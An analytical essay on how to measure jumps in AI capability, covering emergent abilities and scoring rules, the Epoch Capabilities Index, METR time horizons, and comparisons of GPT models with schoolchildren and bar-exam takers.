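A jump from 0% to 67% looks like an ability suddenly appearing. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models don't have it and larger ones do. They argued that nobody could predict such abilities just by extrapolating from the performance of smaller models. This would be a serious problem for forecasts based on the GPT-2-to-GPT-4 jump, because another equal increase in compute might bring many new abilities or few.

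GPT-3's arithmetic seems to fit this description. Brown and colleagues found that the 13-billion-parameter version solved two-digit additions and subtractions about half the time, and every other kind of arithmetic problem less than 10% of the time. The full model solved 94% of three-digit subtractions.

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford University replied with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argued that many of these jumps come from the scoring rule. When they gave GPT-3 models partial credit for arithmetic answers that were nearly right, the sudden improvement became gradual.

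Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right. If it gets each step right 50% of the time, independently of the others, it completes the task about 0.1% of the time (0.5^10).

| Accuracy on each step | Average number of correct steps | Whole task correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 7 | 2.8% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

Each of the first two improvements raises accuracy on each step by 20 points, but the first raises the score for whole tasks by under 3 points and the second raises it by 32. A researcher who scored only whole tasks, and tested only the models with 50% and 90% accuracy per step, would see the ability appear from almost nothing, while one who counted correct steps would see steady progress.

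Multiple-choice tests can hide gradual progress in another way. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 20% and a wrong one 40%, while a larger model gives the right answer 34% and the wrong one 36%. Both models get the question wrong, although the second comes much closer. A third model that gives the right answer 36% and the wrong one 34% gets it right. If many questions switched from wrong to right at about the same model size, the score would stay flat and then shoot up.

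Scoring rules can hide a jump as well as create one. On HumanEval, researchers sometimes let a model try each problem many times and count the problem as solved if any attempt works. Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4 with code-davinci-002, the base model that began the GPT-3.5 series.

| Attempts at each problem | code-davinci-002 | GPT-4 | GPT-4's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 66% | 42 points |
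| 10 | 69% | 80% | 11 points |
| 100 | 92% | 83% | −9 points |

With 100 attempts, the older model scores higher. Zheng and colleagues found a similar pattern within the GPT-3.5 series. They think post-training makes a model more likely to succeed on its first attempt but slightly narrows the range of problems it can solve given many attempts.

But scoring the whole task is sometimes better than giving partial credit, because a program with nine correct steps out of ten usually doesn't work. Chen and colleagues found that correct and incorrect programs often had similar BLEU scores, which measure how closely a program's text resembles a reference solution. A score like this could rise smoothly while the model got no better at writing programs that work.

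Later work supports part of each position. OpenAI successfully forecast GPT-4's programming results using a smoother measure, the average logarithm of a model's success rate on each problem. But OpenAI had to leave out the 15 hardest problems, and the method covers only problems that every model in the comparison solved at least once, because nobody can estimate a success rate from no successes. The forecast therefore doesn't show whether progress is smooth on problems the small models never solved.

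However, the loss thresholds that Du, Zeng and colleagues found on some tests remained even when the scoring rules gave partial credit, so some sudden improvements may be real.

Researchers can also look for very rare successes by letting a model try a problem thousands of times. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists work by Shengding Hu and colleagues on this kind of "infinite resolution evaluation". If a small model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts and a larger one once in 1,000, a test with one attempt gives both zero, even though the larger model succeeds ten times as often. The dispute isn't fully settled, but a score that jumps from zero clearly doesn't by itself show that the underlying ability jumped.

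### What can one shared test establish?

A shared test can establish which model is better at that test. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so luck would typically change a score by less than half a point, and GPT-4's lead of more than 40 points can't be due to chance. But the ranking holds only for a particular way of testing, as the HumanEval results with 100 attempts show.

A test can also put a lower limit on the size of a gap. GPT-3 solved none of HumanEval's 164 problems. A model that solved 1.8% of such problems on average would get all 164 wrong about one time in twenty, so GPT-3's true rate was probably below 1.8%, which is −4.0 in log-odds. GPT-4 solved 67%, which is 0.7, so the gap is probably at least 4.7. It could be far larger, because a score of zero can't distinguish a model that would solve one problem in a hundred from one that would never solve any.

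The estimate becomes unstable as scores approach 100%. Epoch AI reports that o4-mini, another OpenAI model from 2025, scored 99% on HumanEval. If that comes from a single run, the model solved either 162 or 163 problems, and its lead over GPT-4 in log-odds is 3.7 or 4.4 respectively. If it had solved all 164, the lead would be infinite.

A single test can't show whether a second jump was as large as the first, because a test that GPT-2 could partly do is too easy for models much better than GPT-4, and GPT-2 would score zero on a test hard enough for those models. The easier test would give only a minimum size for the second jump, and the harder test would give only a minimum size for the first. Researchers can instead use a different set of tests for each generation, as Epoch AI did for GPT-4 and GPT-5, or combine several tests into one scale by using the scores of models that took more than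 one of them.

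## Can different tests be joined into one long scale?

Epoch AI has joined dozens of benchmarks into one long scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), using the scores of models tested on more than one of them. The index ranks models sensibly, but the distances between their scores depend on assumptions that are hard to check. The index doesn't include GPT-2, and estimates for GPT-3 are very uncertain.

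### How to join two tests

Schools faced this problem long before AI developers did. A pupil who gets 60% on a hard exam may be better than one who gets 80% on an easy exam. Item response theory (IRT) can correct for this by estimating the pupils' ability and the questions' difficulty together. If the pupils who took both exams did much worse on one of them, that exam was probably harder, so IRT adjusts upward the scores of pupils who took only that exam.

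Epoch AI treats each AI model as a pupil and each benchmark as one long question that can earn partial marks. It assumes that

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is the same S-shaped curve as in the Rasch model.

| α(C − D) | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
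| Expected score | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% |

A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. It is steep if the tasks are about equally hard, because models then become able to do most of them at about the same time.

Suppose GPT-3 scores 27% on an easy test and GPT-4 scores 88%. If the test's slope is 1, GPT-3 is 1 unit below the test's difficulty and GPT-4 is 2 units above it, so the gap is 3 units. On a harder test, GPT-4 scores 27% and a later model scores 88%. If the harder test's slope is also 1, the later model is 3 units ahead of GPT-4. If the slope is 2, the same rise in score takes half as much capability, so the later model is only 1.5 units ahead.

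The scores are identical in both cases, so they can't be used to tell whether the later jump was as large as the earlier one. For that, researchers need scores from other models that took both tests. Suppose models A and B score 88% and 95% on the easy test, which puts them 1 unit apart. The harder test has a slope of 1 if they score 27% and 50% on it, and a slope of 2 if they score 27% and 73%.

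This comparison depends on scores near the top of the easy test, where small errors matter a lot. If B had scored 97% on the easy test instead of 95%, A and B would be about 1.5 units apart. The harder test's slope would then be about 1.3 instead of 2, and the later model's lead over GPT-4 would be 2.2 units instead of 1.5, an increase of almost 50%.

### How Epoch AI builds the index

The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. About four-fifths of the 6,802 possible scores were missing. The researchers left out models with fewer than four scores. They then fitted capabilities, difficulties and slopes to the scores, and these accounted for about 86% of the variation.

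The scores don't determine where the scale starts or how large its units are. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling every capability and difficulty while halving the slopes. The researchers fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65.

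They acknowledge that such numbers mean little on their own, and suggest "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jumps" as a more intuitive unit. By this measure o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, is half a jump better than GPT-4. But they add that it would be unclear what tasks a future system two jumps ahead of today's best could do.

For the public index, Epoch AI rescales the numbers so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. Epoch AI's *Overview* puts the number of benchmarks at 41. According to its *Methodology*, a model now needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%. Epoch AI now publishes a 90% interval for each model.

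Slopes differ a lot between benchmarks. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4. But going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and only about 13 on ARC-AGI. The same rise in score therefore counts for almost three times as much progress on WeirdML as on ARC-AGI.

### Where GPT-2 and GPT-3 would go

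The public index leaves out models released before 2023. Epoch AI extended it backwards for a study of trends, accepting older models with as few as three scores, but found only two models from 2019 and 2020, so it started the study in December 2021. Its closest model to the original GPT-3 is InstructGPT, a version with post-training. *Rosetta Stone* also tried adding older models, and placed a similar version of GPT-3 on its scale.

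| | *Rosetta Stone* scale | Extended ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 with post-training | 1.01 | 104.6 |
| GPT-4 | 1.62 | 125.8 |
| GPT-5 | 2.61 | 150 |
| Gap from GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 0.61 | 21.2 |
| Gap from GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 0.99 | 24.2 |

The gap from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is about 60% larger than the one before it on the *Rosetta Stone* scale, but only 14% larger on the extended ECI. Both analyses used the same equation and much of the same data. Many people had found GPT-5 less impressive than GPT-4, and *Rosetta Stone* suggests this is because OpenAI released so many good models in between. The paper also warns that its estimates for early models may be unreliable.

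Older benchmarks such as LAMBADA, HellaSwag and MMLU presumably provide most of the link between GPT-3 and later models, since GPT-3 would score close to zero on most newer ones. The link is imprecise. InstructGPT's 90% interval runs from 80 to 112, so even if GPT-4's score were exactly right, the gap between the two models could be from 14 to 46 points.

It's even harder to guess where GPT-2 would fall. The model closest to it in size on the extended index is OPT-1.3B, a 2022 Meta model with slightly fewer parameters. OPT-1.3B scores 50, so the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 would be about 75 points if GPT-2 were equally capable. But OPT-1.3B's interval runs from 10 to 119, so the jump could be anything from 7 to 116 points. Extending the pre-2024 trend of about 8 points a year backwards instead gives a jump of about 34 points over four years. The index therefore can't establish the size of the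 original jump, and comparing a later jump with it requires a guess about GPT-2.

### The trend since GPT-4

The index tracks recent models much better. Using scores from September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best ordinary models improved by about 6 points a year between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. Since September 2024, the best reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, have improved by about 14 points a year. A gain as large as the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would take four years at the slower rate and less than two at the faster one.

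Epoch AI's earlier study, which didn't separate the two kinds of model, found that progress sped up from about 8 points a year to about 15 in April 2024. The change could plausibly have come at any time from March 2023 to August 2024, and the speedup could have been anywhere from 1.3 to 3.1 times.

An apparent break in a noisy series can also be due to chance. *Rosetta Stone* tested its method for detecting accelerations on simulated data with steady progress, and the method raised a false alarm 38% of the time. Epoch AI's later study used a different test, and a line with a break fitted better than a straight one in most of its resampled datasets.

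### Is a point worth the same everywhere?

Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, meaning that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as a rise from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI points. For example, when the index launched, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon.

Benchmarks in the ECI have different slopes, so ten more points multiply a model's odds of success by about 2.2 on WeirdML and by about 8 on ARC-AGI. If all the slopes were the same, each point would multiply the odds by the same amount on every test, easy or hard, and that would be a clear argument for equal units.

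The other evidence for the scale is that its results are orderly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* fitted the scale without using dates or training compute, yet the best models' capability rose roughly in a straight line over time, and capability rose steadily with the logarithm of compute. Capability scores accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of time horizons, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. The researchers also refitted the scale 100 times with randomly chosen benchmarks removed, and their estimate of progress, about 0.55 units a year, usually stayed between 0.43 and 0.64.

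These results make it hard to dismiss the index as noise, and they support using it to forecast other test scores. They don't show that equal gaps on the index represent equal differences in ability. A scale that stretched the upper end would rank the models in the same order and could predict their scores just as well, but progress on it would curve upwards.

Lewis, who argues that AI capability has no good y-axis, thinks the equal gaps come from the S-curve that Epoch AI assumes. He compares the ECI to IQ. Test designers convert raw scores to IQ by fitting them to a bell curve, so the step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 by convention, not because anyone discovered that the two steps were equal amounts of intelligence.

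A check in the paper illustrates his point. *Rosetta Stone* also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100% in place of the S-curve, and it fitted the scores about equally well. The gains from 50% to 73% and from 73% to 96% are equal on the straight line, but on the S-curve the second is more than twice as large as the first.

Lewis thinks switching every benchmark to another reasonable curve would make little difference overall, because each model is scored on several tests and the errors partly cancel. Even replacing each ECI score with the model's rank produces a similar graph, with a correlation of about 0.97. But rank is a bad measure of distance. If a company split one big upgrade into 100 small releases, the final model would climb 100 places instead of one while being no more capable. A scale can therefore correlate closely with the ECI even if the gaps between its scores are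 meaningless.

He worries more about the assumption that all benchmarks follow the same curve, apart from differences in difficulty and slope. He sees no reason why chess puzzles, science questions and programming tasks should all relate to general ability in the same way. If harder benchmarks had gradually more stretched curves, the same scores could fit either accelerating or slowing progress. Without the assumption of a common curve, the scores determine only the order of the models.

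### Benchmarks designed around current models

People usually design a benchmark so that current models can do some of it but not too much, which means tests change as models improve. If progress slowed but each new benchmark covered a narrower range of ability than the last, models would still climb from low scores to high ones about as quickly as before. IRT can detect this by estimating a steeper slope for the newer benchmarks, but that estimate relies on the common curve.

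Newer benchmarks seem to have steeper slopes. Lewis found that those released since the start of 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, on average. The ratio rises to about 2 when the fit is run without a penalty on extreme values.

Steep slopes exaggerate progress only if the fit underestimates them, as when mistaking a slope of 2 for a slope of 1 doubled the later jump in the example above. If the estimates are right, the equation corrects for steepness by counting each percentage point for less. To explain the whole change from 6 to 14 ECI points a year, the fit would have to understate the newer slopes by a factor of about 2.3 relative to the older ones. If the true slope is 2 and the penalty reduces it to 1.5, the factor is only about 1.3. By this rough calculation, the penalty could explain some of the speed-up but not most of it.

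Around 2024, designers released many benchmarks in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, all of which reasoning models are especially good at. Lewis mainly suspects that as these tests became a larger part of the index, "general capability" came to mean something closer to what the new models did best, which made their scores rise faster.

*Rosetta Stone* checks for a related problem, that companies might train their models to do well on the benchmarks they advertise. It compares benchmarks for which leading companies had published scores with benchmarks for which they hadn't. Models came out only 0.12 units more capable on the advertised ones, which is less than three months of progress, and the difference could have been due to chance. This eases the worry that companies game particular tests, but it is less reassuring about the choice of subjects, since both groups of benchmarks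 could lean towards reasoning.

### What happened when schools joined their tests

Education researchers have tried to build the same kind of long scale to measure how fast children learn. A test for eight-year-olds is too easy for fifteen-year-olds, so they join the tests for successive school years into one scale, which is called vertical scaling. Lewis describes it as notoriously difficult. Some methods compress the upper end of the scale, so children seem to learn less each year as they get older, while others stretch it, so they seem to learn more each year. There is little evidence to show which is right.

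Small errors can compound over a long chain of tests. Suppose a scale joins eight yearly tests, and each join makes the next year's learning look 10% larger than it should, an error that would be hard to notice at any single join. After seven joins, a year of learning at the top of the scale looks almost twice as large as the same amount at the bottom (1.1^7 = 1.95).

A scale from GPT-2 to current models needs a similar chain of tests, from predicting a missing word to research-level mathematics. The data are also weaker than in schools, where a test can have hundreds of questions, each answered by thousands of pupils. The ECI covers a few dozen benchmarks and about 200 models, and most models have been tested on fewer than half of the benchmarks.

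### Cross-checks

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares the ECI with METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, an index made from individual mathematics questions, and an index made from WeirdML. Progress sped up on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. On all three, reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models had.

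Progress on WeirdML didn't speed up. Epoch AI suggests this may be because WeirdML allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. It cautions that the measures showing faster progress mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers. Developers can easily use such tasks for reinforcement learning, and progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

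Lewis thinks the three measures may agree because they share a flaw in how they join tests. Only one of the benchmarks in the mathematics index dates from before 2024, and its slope is 30–40% shallower than the others'. METR's measure joins a set of tasks that take people seconds to a set of much longer ones. Longer tasks usually require many correct steps in a row, so the longer set probably has a steeper slope, and progress would seem to speed up when models reached it. WeirdML, a single benchmark with a shallow slope, has no such join and shows no speed-up. Lewis calls this far from conclusive and admits he may be seeing what he wants to see.

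A commenter on Lewis's post asked what evidence could settle the matter, and suggested refitting the ECI with other common curves or rating each model using only benchmarks older than the model. Lewis replied that he expects the speed-up to survive both tests, perhaps slightly weakened by the second. He wouldn't take that as proof that the scale is sound, but he would take the speed-up's disappearance as strong evidence against the scale. He also allowed that reasoning may be a larger part of ability at higher levels, in which case an index that shifts towards reasoning would be tracking what people care about.

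The speed-up is therefore better supported than any estimate of its size. Only a fairly large error in the scale could turn 14 points a year into 6, but a much smaller one could change whether a gap of 24 points is really larger than a gap of 21.

### One scale or four?

A single scale also works only if all the tests measure mainly the same ability. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), by researchers at the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, shows how this condition fails when people are placed on the same scale as models. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI but little better than chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Many models do well on GPQA but poorly on ARC-AGI, so no single ranking of people and models can fit both results.

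The researchers therefore described each model and each group of people by four abilities instead of one. They named these fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (working through long tasks) and legacy QA (older question-and-answer tests). This version predicted scores that weren't used to fit it much better than a version with a single ability.

Because only 6% of the possible scores existed, repeated runs of the program at first settled on different sets of abilities. The runs agreed only after the researchers added assumptions, including that each new model in a family probably improves on the last. This last assumption is reasonable, but it builds some of the progress being measured into the scale.

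Old and new jumps are hard to compare because models have mostly been tested on the benchmarks of their own time. Nobody has run the benchmarks that best define the "legacy QA" ability on models released after mid-2024, including the leading models of 2026. GPT-3's place on a long scale depends largely on such tests, while the newest models' places depend on mathematics and long programming tasks. Two 20-point gaps at opposite ends of the ECI may therefore reflect gains in rather different abilities. This matters less for models released close together, which usually have many tests in common.

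### Time horizons

METR's time horizon is the other long scale, and it includes GPT-2. METR records how long people take to do tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. The estimate uses the same S-curve as the ECI, but replaces capability with the logarithm of the time horizon and difficulty with the logarithm of the task's length. The figures below come from data that Epoch AI published with its study of trends.

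| | Time horizon | Average score on METR's tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.04 minutes (about 2 seconds) | 10% |
| GPT-3 | 0.15 minutes (9 seconds) | 16% |
| GPT-4 | 5.4 minutes | 36% |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 70% |

The time horizon grew only about 4-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-3 but 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Training compute, as estimated in the same data, grew more in the first step (about 160-fold) than in the second (about 70-fold). The 160-fold figure is about twice as high as the one in Aschenbrenner's table because it is based on the assumption that OpenAI went through GPT-2's training text only about 20 times. But the estimate of GPT-2's time horizon is very rough. Its interval runs from almost zero to 0.13 minutes, and the upper end is close to the estimate for GPT-3.

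Epoch AI compares the 36-fold increase in time horizon from GPT-3 to GPT-4 with a 25-fold increase from GPT-4 to GPT-5. On a logarithmic scale, the later gap is 0.9 times as large as the earlier one, because ln 25 is 3.2 and ln 36 is 3.6. In minutes, the time horizon rose by about 5 and then by about 132, so the later gap is about 25 times as large. In average score, the gaps are 20 and 34 percentage points, so the later one is 1.7 times as large.

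The argument for counting minutes is that employers pay for work by the hour. A model that can do a two-hour task can take over more work than one that can do a five-minute task, and a minute is the same length everywhere on the scale. But counting minutes gives odd results. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had 719. Lewis points out that, in minutes, this one update would be a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5.

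Logarithms avoid this, and they fit how people work. Lewis suggests the time a person needs grows exponentially with a task's difficulty. An adult can recall an answer from the times tables in a second but might need weeks with textbooks to solve a problem from a doctoral exam. Skilled people also tend to be faster by a constant factor. METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as the people it hired to time some of the tasks, but few would call them ten times as intelligent. If the time needed does grow exponentially with difficulty, each doubling of the time horizon is a roughly equal step in ability.

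But equal steps in ability need not be equally useful. Going from one-second tasks to two-second tasks is a doubling, as is going from one-day tasks to two-day tasks, but an employer would care much more about the longer tasks. Counting minutes makes sense for estimating how much work AI can take over, but using logarithms makes more sense for measuring how much more able the models have become.

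The choice between a logarithmic and a linear scale greatly affects a forecast. From GPT-2 to GPT-4, the time horizon rose by a factor of about 130, or by a little over 5 minutes. Another jump of the same size from GPT-4 would bring the time horizon to roughly 12 hours on the logarithmic scale, but only about 11 minutes on the linear one.

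## Do comparisons with schoolchildren measure the jump?

Comparisons with schoolchildren show that models improved a great deal between GPT-2 and GPT-4, but they don't measure how much. People disagree about which age each model matches, and no child has the same mix of abilities as any of the models. School years would be a poor unit even if everyone agreed on the ages, because children learn more in some years than in others.

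### From preschooler to high-school student

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner takes what impressed people about each model and asks at what age a child would impress people by doing the same.

| | Compared with | What impressed people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Preschooler | Sometimes wrote a half-coherent paragraph or answered a simple factual question |
| GPT-3 | Elementary-school pupil | Told longer stories, corrected grammar, wrote simple poems and code |
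| GPT-4 | Smart high-school student | Wrote and debugged complicated code, solved competition maths problems, beat most students on exams |

Aschenbrenner's examples show the models at their best. One of the GPT-2 samples he reproduces, a paragraph about the American Civil War, was the best of ten tries. GPT-2 could barely count to five, and its summaries of articles were hardly better than three sentences picked at random from the text. Aschenbrenner admits the analogy to schoolchildren is imperfect, but thinks it is still informative.

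The main advantage of the comparison with schoolchildren is that it covers GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4, which hardly any test does. In *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*, for instance, GPT-4 got 75.7% of the multiple-choice questions right. An early version of GPT-3 with post-training got 34.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, and the entry for GPT-2 is "N/A". The comparison is also easy to understand, since most people know roughly what a four-year-old and a seventeen-year-old can do.

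### Which age?

Two of OpenAI's leaders have compared GPT-3 to people of different ages. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, called it "toddler-level" in an interview that Digital Trends reported in June 2024. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said in August 2025 that it had felt like a high-school student, according to the BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'*.

| | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | Next step |
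|---|---|---|---|
| Murati | Toddler | Smart high-school student | PhD level on specific tasks |
| Aschenbrenner | Elementary-school pupil | Smart high-school student | PhD or expert level |
| Altman | High-school student | College student | PhD-level expert |

Suppose a toddler is 2, an elementary-school pupil 8, a high-school student 17, a college student 20 and someone with a new PhD 28. In Murati's version, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 is 15 years and the next is 11, so the later step is smaller. In Altman's, the steps are 3 and 8 years, so the later step is almost three times as large. These were casual remarks, not meant as measurements. But all three people had worked at OpenAI and knew the models well, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain the disagreement.

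### Models don't grow up like children

The writer Sarah Constantin objected that GPT-2 didn't write like a small child, because its text sounded adult but was illogical. She noted that GPT-4 can answer more questions than any high-school student but doesn't start anything by itself. The journalist Kelsey Piper similarly wrote in *Where AI predictions go wrong* (Vox, 2024) that GPT-3 was much better than elementary-school pupils at most academic tasks but much worse at picking up a new skill from a few examples.

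Even among high-school students, GPT-4's rank varies widely from exam to exam. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* gives its results on Advanced Placement exams, which American high-school students take for college credit. GPT-4 got the top mark in art history but did better than only 8–22% of students in English literature. It also took two American mathematics competitions. It placed around the middle on the harder one, for pupils up to twelfth grade, but between the 6th and 12th percentiles on the easier one, for pupils up to tenth grade. Its score on the easier one was 30 out of 150, the average score from guessing. OpenAI extrapolated the competition percentiles, so they are very uncertain.

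In *CogLM*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the mental ages of models with a test. Its 1,220 multiple-choice questions cover ten abilities from Jean Piaget's theory of how children's thinking develops. They gave samples of the questions to people aged 6 to 20 and used 141 valid questionnaires to build and check a formula that predicts age from scores corrected for guessing. The formula gave an age of 6.5 for OPT 6.7B, a Meta base model about four times the size of GPT-2. It gave 16.1 for GPT-3.5 and 20.0 for GPT-4.

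Those ages are fairly close to Aschenbrenner's, but the scores behind them don't look like a child's. OPT 6.7B did slightly worse than guessing on questions such as whether a ball is still on the table once a cloth covers it. In Piaget's theory, children understand this by the age of two. OPT scored 14% on planning, an ability from the stage that begins at about twelve, while GPT-3.5, supposedly ten years older, scored only 7%. Adults scored 96% on planning and GPT-4 scored 59%, although GPT-4 scored 99% on deduction.

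The test also has a narrow range. The published scores and ages imply that a model that guessed every answer would be rated about 3.7 years old, and one with a perfect score about 23. A model could therefore be rated a "preschooler" without knowing anything, and no model could be rated much older than GPT-4.

Aschenbrenner accepts that GPT-4 is uneven, but blames most of its gaps on hobbling and thinks "the raw intelligence is (mostly) there". He may be right, but this explanation makes the comparison hard to test, because one can attribute any failure to hobbling. Wang and colleagues tried two common remedies on GPT-3.5, having it reason step by step and taking its most common answer out of 40. Neither helped much, although others might have.

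In *Evaluating Cognitive Age Alignment in Interactive AI Agents*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI agent can behave like a child of a chosen age, which could be useful in a tutor. They built ten browser tasks modelled on a standard intelligence test for children aged 6 to 16. When told only to act a certain age, most agents still tried to get everything right, and their scores had little relation to that age. Detailed instructions based on data from real children helped the stronger models, but more with language than with memory or visual reasoning. Children's vocabulary, memory and reasoning grow with age, whereas models don't have human limits on memory and attention.

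We can learn about people from their exam results partly because certain human abilities usually go together. A student who passes a calculus exam can almost certainly remember a phone number and follow a simple plan, though the exam tests neither. *Position* (2025), which argues against giving AI systems human tests, says researchers must first check that a test measures the same thing in AI systems as in people, a property called measurement invariance. Without that check, we can't rule out that a model with a seventeen-year-old's exam results has few of a seventeen-year-old's other abilities.

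### Why test designers distrust ages

Test designers call this kind of score an age equivalent, the age at which the typical child gets a particular raw score. A grade equivalent uses school years instead, so 8.4 means the typical score after four months of eighth grade, as the University of Minnesota explains. *Interpretation problems of age and grade equivalents*, from the test publisher Pearson, advises against using either to diagnose children or decide where to place them.

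A year of age doesn't stand for a fixed amount of learning. In Pearson's example from a vocabulary test, a raw score of 50 is typical at 4 years 0 months and 55 at 4 years 4 months, while 165 is typical at 16 years 4 months and 170 at 18 years 2 months. The same five-point gain corresponds to four months at one end of the scale and 22 months at the other. Pearson says age equivalents can't be added, subtracted or averaged, but forecasting "another" jump requires adding them.

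Aschenbrenner says that AI is developing about three times as fast as a child. If a preschooler is 4 and a high-school student is 17, models advanced 13 years in four years, and at that pace they would reach the level of a 30-year-old four years after GPT-4. But people learn much less between 17 and 30 than between 4 and 17. On the vocabulary test, the typical child gains 115 points between 4 years and 16 years 4 months. Even if people kept gaining five points every 22 months, they would gain only about 34 points over the next 12 years 4 months.

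One could instead ask for another 115 points, but no age group typically scores that high, so the result couldn't be expressed as an age. Perhaps for this reason, Aschenbrenner's comparison uses stages that nearly everyone passes through up to high school, then switches to people with PhDs and the best experts in a field, a highly selected group that most people never join.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

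Pearson prefers scores that show where a person stands among others of the same age. OpenAI's exam percentiles similarly show where GPT-4 would stand among the people who took each exam. The best-known percentile put it in the top tenth on the bar exam, but Eric Martínez disputed this in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024).

GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400. The organisation that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles, and Martínez found no source in OpenAI's report for the percentile it gave. Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023) traces the figure to the researchers who ran the simulated exam, who had used results from Illinois's February 2019 exam. Most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they tend to score lower. Martínez compared GPT-4 with other groups.

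| Compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test takers | about 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
| July test takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| People taking it for the first time | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time takers who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last two rows are estimates that assume scores follow a bell curve. About 31% of first-time takers score below 270, the most common pass mark, and 62% score below GPT-4. GPT-4 therefore beats 31 of every 69 first-time takers who pass, or 45%.

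The percentile gap between the models also depends on the comparison group. GPT-3.5 scored 213, which was 85 points below GPT-4. That puts them 80 percentile points apart by OpenAI's figures, 60 among first-time takers and 45 among those who passed.

Daniel Martin Katz and Michael Bommarito, two of the researchers who gave GPT-4 the exam, told Reuters that they stood by the 90th percentile. They called it conservative because they had excluded GPT-4's high essay scores and compared the model with people who took the exam before the pandemic, which may have set law students back. Neither reason addresses how many February test takers were retaking the exam, so Martínez's July figure seems fairer for test takers in general.

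He also reran the multiple-choice section and got almost exactly the original result. But he doubts the essay scores, because the graders had no official marking guide or training in marking this exam, and at first they knew which essays were GPT-4's. The multiple-choice score also depended on the prompt. GPT-4 would have been at the 64th percentile of first-time takers with a bare request to answer each question, and at the 87th with a carefully designed prompt.

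These disputes hardly affect the claim that GPT-4 passed, since its score was well above 270. Martínez himself calls the improvement over GPT-3.5 an impressive leap.

### Where does an AI researcher belong?

Aschenbrenner's chart puts effective compute on one axis and his human comparisons on the other, with an automated AI researcher near the top. Piper called the axis of human comparisons "completely invented" and asked why the researcher should be six OOMs above GPT-4 and not five, seven or ten. The job might also need kinds of progress that hadn't happened between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and then the distance to it couldn't be counted in such steps. She quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought AGI by 2027 was plausible only because "we have no idea what the distance is to human-level research".

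Aschenbrenner gives a partial answer in an addendum to his chapter. He accepts that nobody knows how much effective compute AGI needs, but thinks forecasters should spread that uncertainty over orders of magnitude of compute rather than years. Developers are adding orders of magnitude unusually fast this decade, and he expects them to slow down in the early 2030s, when spending can't keep growing as quickly. He concludes that AGI is most likely to arrive this decade, and that if it doesn't, it may be a long way off.

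This argument needs a range for how far the AI researcher is above GPT-4, but not the comparison with children. If a forecaster thinks the distance is equally likely to be anything up to 10 OOMs, Aschenbrenner's 5 OOMs by the end of 2027 would give a 50% chance of getting there. If the range goes up to 20 OOMs, the chance is 25%. Calling GPT-4 a smart high-school student doesn't help the forecaster choose between the two ranges.

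### Is a rough comparison enough?

Defenders of the comparison can reply that it only has to show a large change, and it does. Murati, Aschenbrenner and Altman all place GPT-4 above GPT-3, though they disagree about how far. Someone in 2024 who expected AI to stay roughly as it was could reasonably have changed their mind after seeing how different GPT-2 and GPT-4 were. The comparison also conveys the size of the change better than some more careful measures, such as OpenAI's finding that people preferred GPT-4's answer to GPT-3.5's on 70% of prompts.

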